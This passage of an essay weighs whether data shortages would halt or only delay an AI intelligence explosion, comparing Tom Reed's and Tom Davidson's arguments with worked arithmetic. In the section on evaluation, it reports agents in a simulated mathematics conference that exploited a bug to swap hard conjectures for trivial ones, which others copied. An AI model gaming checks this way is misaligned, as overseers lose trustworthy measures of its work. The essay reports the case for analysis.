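The data's owner also has to agree to share it. Employees may fear that the data will expose their mistakes, and lawyers worry about privacy, trade secrets and who would be responsible for a leak. Banks often grant access for one project at a time and require a named person to approve it. An AI company has to repeat this process with each client. Money helps with some of these obstacles, and Tom Davidson's plan for AI companies to record workers and buy firms' data assumes that it would help a lot.

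American hospitals show how long such a change can take even when money is available. In 2009 Congress created incentives for adopting electronic health records, and the government eventually paid out more than $30 billion. The share of hospitals with at least a basic system rose from about 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015, but many of the systems still could not easily exchange records.

AI could speed up several of these steps. Current models can read scans, match labels and write programs that convert one format into another. Companies have also become much more eager to collect their data since they began to see its value. An AI agent working as an employee might get an employee's access. It could then learn on the job without the firm handing its archive to an AI company, though the contract would determine whether what it learned could be used outside the firm.

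## Whether a data shortage would stop an acceleration or only delay it

Tom Reed and Tom Davidson have written the fullest cases for and against a data bottleneck, Reed in May 2026 and Davidson in September. Reed asks whether a company that has automated AI research could soon have a system better than people at nearly everything. Davidson asks that too, but first asks whether AI research itself would keep speeding up.

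### Reed's argument from practice

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, observes that AI systems get good at what they can practise, which makes their abilities very uneven. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to practise law. As an example of how companies now add skills, Reed cites Mechanize's account that one engineer spends a week building an environment to fix one failure in a leading model. Reed thinks that if this kind of practice improved models broadly, AI companies would have demonstrated it by now. The lack of a demonstration is weak evidence, because the companies publish little, and in some experiments practice on mathematics did raise scores in other subjects.

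Reed argues that for most work, the web holds descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Programming is the main exception, because the code online is the work itself. There is no similar record of how a founder negotiates an investment. Reed compares training on text about such tasks to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to program as well as it does today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most fields are in that position now. At $50 an hour, 20 billion hours would cost a trillion dollars.

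Better sample efficiency would not help where there is no data at all. Reed also doubts that the industry has improved sample efficiency much, for the reasons Beren Millidge gives.

Reed has two objections to the idea that AI systems could simulate the missing practice. One is that a system with no access to the real task can't tell whether it is improving. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. A company that optimised against such tests in every field would get what he calls a Goodhart singularity, in which test scores approach superintelligence but actual skills do not.

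Reed's other objection, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Millions of people reveal what they want by what they buy, and that information doesn't exist until they act, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator would have nothing to copy. Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but the other players make the plan useless within about five minutes.

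The objection about markets is convincing for facts that can't be worked out from existing records, such as what a buyer will prefer. It applies much less to AI research, where a company can test a new training method by running it. Reed accepts that programming is different and that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer there. His essay is therefore mainly an argument that a shortage of data would limit an acceleration to narrow capabilities. He went further when he spoke to Transformer, saying that AI research also depends on skills that take real experience to learn, such as designing experiments and running huge computing clusters. He expects an automated researcher to be particularly weak at inventing new paradigms.

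### Davidson's three phases

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson divides future progress into three phases and considers how a data shortage would affect each. In the first, companies keep scaling up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. In the second, a software intelligence explosion takes place inside a data centre. In the third, AI learns the thousands of specialised jobs in the rest of the economy.

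He dates the start of the explosion to when a company's AI systems, working alone, would make as much research progress as its human researchers would without any AI developed after 2020. Because people and AI complement each other, he expects the two together to supply perhaps ten times as much research labour as the people alone. By his rough calculation, software would then improve about three times as fast and AI overall about twice as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic is already close to the twofold figure, although people still direct the work there.

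Davidson concedes that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Companies have plenty of code but few examples of good judgement about what to research. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, they may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the job. A commenter on Epoch AI's Substack expects companies to have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom RL environments by the time they automate AI research, and cites this as one of the main reasons to doubt an explosion driven by software alone. But a large cost before the explosion would only postpone it, and the cost would have to recur with each new generation of AI to prevent it.

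Davidson thinks the quantity of data hardly matters for the explosion itself. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate software progress, which by definition means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. Past progress required more and more experiments, but researchers can reuse the same data in each one. A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't train on vastly more data anyway. However, he thinks many algorithms may have helped only because training runs kept growing. If progress would have been half as fast with constant training compute, his estimate of $r$, the return to software research, should be halved, and an $r$ that low could prevent an explosion. He counts this problem as a shortage of compute, since it would arise however much data the company had.

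Reed and Davidson agree on more than the titles of their work suggest. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible and that the world almost certainly won't look normal in 50 years. Davidson thinks a system produced by a software explosion would at first lack the data for most real jobs. Both think today's models need far too many examples, and both expect AI research to be one of the easiest fields to automate. They disagree mainly about how long data shortages would delay progress. Davidson would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of the explosion, and he guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of its end. Reed told Transformer that small frictions in collecting and using new data could add several years.

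### The human-quality ceiling and the paradigm tax

Davidson expects two data problems to slow the explosion. One concerns the human-quality ceiling, his term for the best data that people can supply, directly or through things they have built. The ceiling is higher than a demonstration by a good undergraduate but lower than one by a future superintelligence. So far, companies have moved their data up towards this ceiling by filtering out bad pages or hiring better experts. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models.

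Once AI needs better data than the best human experts can produce, it would have to make that data itself. It could work on a problem for a long time, write down the result and train the next model to reach it quickly. It could also set itself problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Human experts already build environments around tasks they can't solve themselves, and a model's successful attempts at those tasks are already beyond the expert level. Davidson expects making such data to be harder than extracting what experts know, so progress would slow down once, when data quality passes that level.

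He adds that data in many fields has been close to the ceiling for some time. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. The acceleration at Anthropic is mild evidence for this, because programming is among the fields where companies have bought the most expert work. But Anthropic could still use human experts, and it may have increased other inputs fast enough to hide a slowdown.

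The other problem is what Davidson calls the paradigm tax. Today's models understand the Transformer network design because millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs explain or use it. If an AI system invents a replacement, there will be no such literature. The inventor can write about it, but a model that learns inefficiently won't master a technique from a handful of papers. AI could therefore fall behind people at using the methods it invents, even if it matches them at using the methods it inherited. New programming languages and new ways of organising research would create the same problem, and would also make many old training environments less useful.

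A company could have AI write the large and varied body of examples that models need to learn each new technique, or it could find ways for models to learn from fewer examples. It could also skip promising techniques that its models would struggle to use, but that would slow progress too. The need for extra data would disappear once AI learned as efficiently as people do. AI might then have an advantage with newly invented techniques, because no person would have years of experience with them and thousands of copies of a model could practise them at once.

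The Kalamang experiment, in which a model learned to translate from a grammar and a word list in its prompt, suggests that models can already learn some new material without a large literature. Translation is an easier test than research, though. A reader commenting on the Forethought essay argues that research at a moving frontier requires a sense of which ideas are worth trying, which researchers must keep updating from a few recent results. If that takes human-level sample efficiency, AI research might not be able to accelerate until somebody has achieved it, yet the intelligence explosion is supposed to produce that advance. Davidson answers that AI can compensate for lower sample efficiency with speed, numbers and constant checking.

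### When a handicap ends an acceleration

Davidson argues that neither problem would prevent progress from accelerating, because each would make every step harder by roughly the same proportion. Suppose that without a data shortage, going from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI would take four months, and reaching superintelligence would take one more month. If a shortage makes both steps take 50% longer, they take six months and one and a half months. Progress is slower, but the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first.

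The arithmetic is right, and a longer series shows what it depends on. Suppose the first step takes 12 months and each step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. If $h_n$ is the factor by which the data shortage lengthens step $n$, that step takes

$$t_n = 12 \times 0.7^{\,n-1} \times h_n$$

months. Progress accelerates as long as $h_n$ grows by less than $1/0.7$, or about 1.43 times, from each step to the next.

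| Effect of the data shortage | First five steps (months) | Total if the steps continued forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 | 40 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18, 12.6, 8.8, 6.2, 4.3 | 60 months |
| Handicap grows 1.2-fold per step | 12, 10.1, 8.5, 7.1, 6.0 | 75 months |
| Handicap grows 1.43-fold per step | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | No limit |
| Handicap grows 1.6-fold per step | 12, 13.4, 15.1, 16.9, 18.9 | No limit |
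| Every step takes six months longer | 18, 14.4, 11.9, 10.1, 8.9 | No limit |

The handicap in the last row is also constant, but it is a fixed number of months instead of a fixed percentage. A six-month delay adds half to a 12-month step and triples a three-month one. Steps get shorter at first, but none can take less than six months, so progress settles into a steady pace. Davidson's conclusion therefore holds only if the delay shrinks along with the rest of the work. That is reasonable if AI makes the data by thinking, since faster or more efficient AI would also make data faster. If each generation has to wait for experts to build tasks or for a field trial to end, the delay won't shrink.

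A one-time slowdown could also look like the end of an acceleration. If the 50% handicap begins at the third step, the steps take 12, 8.4, 8.8, 6.2 and 4.3 months. Someone watching at the time would see the third step take longer than the second and might conclude that the acceleration had ended. The whole series would still finish in about 50 months.

The figure of 1.43 holds only if each step takes 0.7 times as long as the last. In Eth and Davidson's model, each doubling of software takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before, so 0.7 corresponds to an $r$ of about 2. With Epoch's median estimate of 1.4, the ratio is 0.82, and a handicap that grew by 22% per doubling would end the acceleration. If $r$ is 3, the handicap would have to grow by nearly 60%. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents a calculation in which compute bottlenecks push the return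 below 1, in which case progress would slow even without a data shortage.

Davidson's guess that the explosion would take at most twice as long is less secure than his claim that it would accelerate. In the example, the total exceeds 80 months, double the original 40, if the handicap grows by more than about 21% per step. With an $r$ of 1.4, growth of 11% would be enough. The explosion could therefore still accelerate but take three or four times as long as it would without the handicap.

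These calculations count only growth beyond the historical trend, because past estimates of $r$ already include any steady increase in the difficulty of making good data. Davidson considers the possibility that data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the human-quality ceiling. This growing difficulty would already be slowing progress, and it would stop growing once the data passed the ceiling, so the explosion would be faster than past trends suggest. He thinks a sudden handicap is more likely, because making data from scratch is a different kind of work from extracting what people already know.

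### Would the handicap grow?

Davidson expects a constant handicap because no step above the ceiling can draw on the stock of human data, so losing that data affects every step equally. But this shows only that human data doesn't help with any of those steps. The resources needed to make a replacement could still rise or fall as AI improves.

Checking a model's work might become harder. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, calls this "the Evaluation Problem". People can judge whether a model's work is as good as an expert's, but they have nothing to compare it with when it is well beyond any expert's, and human graders would be too slow. Strong optimisation also finds gaps in the automatic checks that replace them. The report describes a simulated conference at which AI agents tried to prove increasingly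 difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon did the same. Some agents objected publicly and tried to alert the organisers, which suggests that AI could help to police such checks.

Genewein and colleagues are less worried about running out of data. They expect the supply of human text to fall behind the growth of models, but they think companies could use more computing power to generate, simulate and collect other data at a similar pace. They call this data shortage "a friction but not a fundamental blocker". That judgement applies to progress driven mainly by increasing computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, generating data would take computing time away from research or training.

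The self-play experiments are the closest thing to direct evidence about whether the handicap grows. By the end of the run that Pu and colleagues studied, fewer than 1% of new tasks were useful. If 10% had been useful at first, the system would have had to generate more than ten times as many tasks to find each useful one. R-Zero's training answers also became less reliable with each round, so the handicap grew in both loops. Bailey and colleagues kept a longer run going by adding a model that judged the problems, so better design can limit the handicap. All of these systems used small models and a fixed learning algorithm, whereas in an explosion the algorithm would improve as well.

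Companies keep having to buy harder human-made tasks to replace the ones already solved, which also suggests that they have to pay more over time for the same improvement in their models. But no public data series shows how much more.

Training data may instead become easier to produce, because better models make fewer useless tasks and write better tests. AI companies can also observe AI research directly, since it happens in their own offices. If a model keeps choosing bad experiments, its developers can study the failures and build training material for that weakness. This would be harder to do for a model that was bad at running hospitals. For AI research, the handicap seems unlikely to grow by 40% or more at every step, though it could grow by 10% or 20%. Davidson's claim that progress would keep accelerating is therefore more plausible than his guess that the explosion would take no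 more than twice as long.

### Could AI find a better learning algorithm?

Much of Davidson's case that the data problem would end quickly depends on AI inventing a method that learns from as few examples as people do. Dwarkesh Patel agrees that the AI companies are betting on this, but he doesn't say whether it will work. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast), he argues that recent progress has come mostly from wider and better data, and that training has hardly become more sample-efficient. For each new skill, hundreds of experts write examples, scoring guides and explanations of their reasoning. Suppliers advertise for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files.

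Larger models alone won't fix this. In the Chinchilla researchers' formula for a model's error, the parameters and the data contribute separate terms, $A/N^{\alpha}$ and $B/D^{\beta}$, so even an infinitely large model keeps all of the error that comes from limited data. If a developer starts from the best balance of size and data for its compute and then makes the model infinitely large, it can reach the same error with less data by a factor of

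$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With the estimated exponents, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, this is about 8.5. Patel gives roughly 10 and compares it with the gap between people and models, which he estimates at a factor of thousands to millions. The result suggests that progress on this problem needs a new idea. It doesn't limit what a different algorithm could do, because the formula describes only one family of models trained in one way.

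Patel's other evidence is that openly available models trail the best private ones by only about four months. Developers can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but they can't copy its training tricks that way, so he infers that data drives most of the progress. The inference is shaky because researchers could also keep the gap small by taking tricks to new employers or rediscovering them.

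He also doubts that inefficiency matters much for common office tasks. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never earn back the cost. An AI company pays for that training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. Companies could therefore earn large revenues with inefficient algorithms, and they would spend some of that money on more data.

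Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finds it odd that some people who expect human-like learners soon are also enthusiastic about training models on one checkable skill after another. Such learners would make most of that training unnecessary. But a company might reasonably buy training tasks now even if it expected them to be obsolete in two years, because it needs the revenue and better AI researchers in the meantime.

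If AI researchers found an efficient algorithm by practising on digital tasks, it would still have to work elsewhere. Davidson replies that people who doubt it would are confusing trained models with the algorithms that train them. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. The Transformer was designed for text and also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped the human brain long before anyone did abstract mathematics, yet people can learn it. AI companies could also test for transfer by developing a method on programming and mathematics, trying it on World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and government computer systems, and revising it until it worked on all of them.

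These examples support different parts of his claim. AlphaZero learned several games, but each had exact rules that the program could use to play millions of games against itself. The Transformer's design transferred to robotics, but it still needs a great many demonstrations there, so the ability to learn from few examples did not come with it. Only the human example shows both transfer to a new task and learning from few examples. Writing is about five thousand years old, far too recent for evolution to have adapted the brain to it much, yet most children can learn to read.

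Reed uses evolution to argue the opposite. He thinks automated researchers would need a broad set of real problems to tell a good continual-learning algorithm from a bad one, because evolution had such a set. Life on the savanna included weather, animals, injuries and other people's schemes. Digital tasks are numerous, but most can be restarted on request and give a quick, clear result. An algorithm selected on them could depend on both features without anyone noticing. Davidson's plan allows for this by including a few real tasks among the tests, which is a reasonable answer if a few are enough, but nobody has shown how many it would take.

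In May 2026 Herbie Bradley and David Rein discussed whether existing data would be enough for an ideal learning algorithm. It might be enough for many skills, because textbooks, videos and court records contain far more than current models extract, and people become competent with much less data. It would not be enough to settle facts that existing records leave open. Reed also credits Bradley with the point that the work worth automating changes as AI spreads, so a data set that was complete when the company collected it would gradually go out of date.

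Genewein and colleagues discuss a deeper obstacle, which they call the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained on human text can only recombine human concepts. They doubt that a model trained on the same amount of text, but with only pre-Newtonian science, could reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, AI would have to form new concepts from raw measurements and test them against the world, and its intelligence might grow no faster than experimental science. This would be the fixed delay in the last row of the table, and it would affect physics and biology more than the search for learning algorithms, where most tests are computations. They also note that large groups of human-level systems might achieve superhuman results even if no single system got past the barrier.

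### A thousand workers for four months

For the third phase, Davidson proposes that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear video cameras for four months. AI would then have more than 300 years of experience of that job. At 160 working hours a month, this is 640,000 hours, over twice the amount of robot data that Generalist AI had announced by late 2025. If a company paid each worker an extra $10 an hour, one job would cost $6.4 million and a thousand jobs would cost $6.4 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford.

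Reed told Transformer that he expects such a plan to take much longer. Even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera, described what they were doing and answered the AI's questions, it would take months of recording just to get started. He expects the first attempt to fail, and researchers would then have to learn how to use a kind of data nobody had used before. People who build training environments also say that recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current methods. Davidson can accept all of this, because he assumes the software explosion has already produced a learner as efficient as a person. If it hasn't, 300 years of experience may be far too little, since Waymo's cars needed much more than that.

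Even for an efficient learner, recordings of a thousand people working for four months would not be equivalent to 300 years of one career. They would show many ordinary days but might miss the end of the financial year or a machine that fails once a decade. They also wouldn't show how most long projects turned out. A manager who approved a new product in March would still be waiting for its sales figures in July. Old company records could fill some of these gaps, since they include decisions whose results are already known. Davidson says skills specific to one role would take longer to learn because the AI would have to follow the only person who has them.

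Davidson is less sure that companies would agree to share their data. What a firm knows about its own business is often its main advantage, and a model trained on that knowledge could end up helping competitors. He thinks an AI company could offer more than the firm would ever have earned from its data, but in a footnote to the Forethought essay he gives an example in which even generous offers fail. Three firms, which make bread, butter and cheese, each earn $1 a year from the sandwich industry. If only two sell their data, the industry earns $5, but the third firm is now the scarce supplier and takes $4. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they had before. If all three sell, the industry earns $9, but at least one firm gets no more than $3 and would have done better to hold out for $4. There may therefore be no stable deal, even though every firm could gain from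 one.

Davidson's preferred solution is an exclusive contract. The AI company trains a model on one firm's data and uses it only for that firm, so the firm keeps its advantage. The model would learn more slowly than if many firms pooled their data, and the firm would have to trust the AI company. Employees might also resist training their replacements. Davidson thinks competition would overcome most of this resistance, because firms that refused would fall behind the first in their industry to agree. This argument is more convincing for software companies and banks than for hospitals, schools or government departments, which seldom go out of business when a rival adopts new technology.

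Reed thinks the owners of such data have more bargaining power than they realise. If they hold out, AI companies might enter industries themselves and record their own staff. That would let them collect data without anyone else's permission, but they would still have to build factories, hire workers and wait to see whether customers bought the products.
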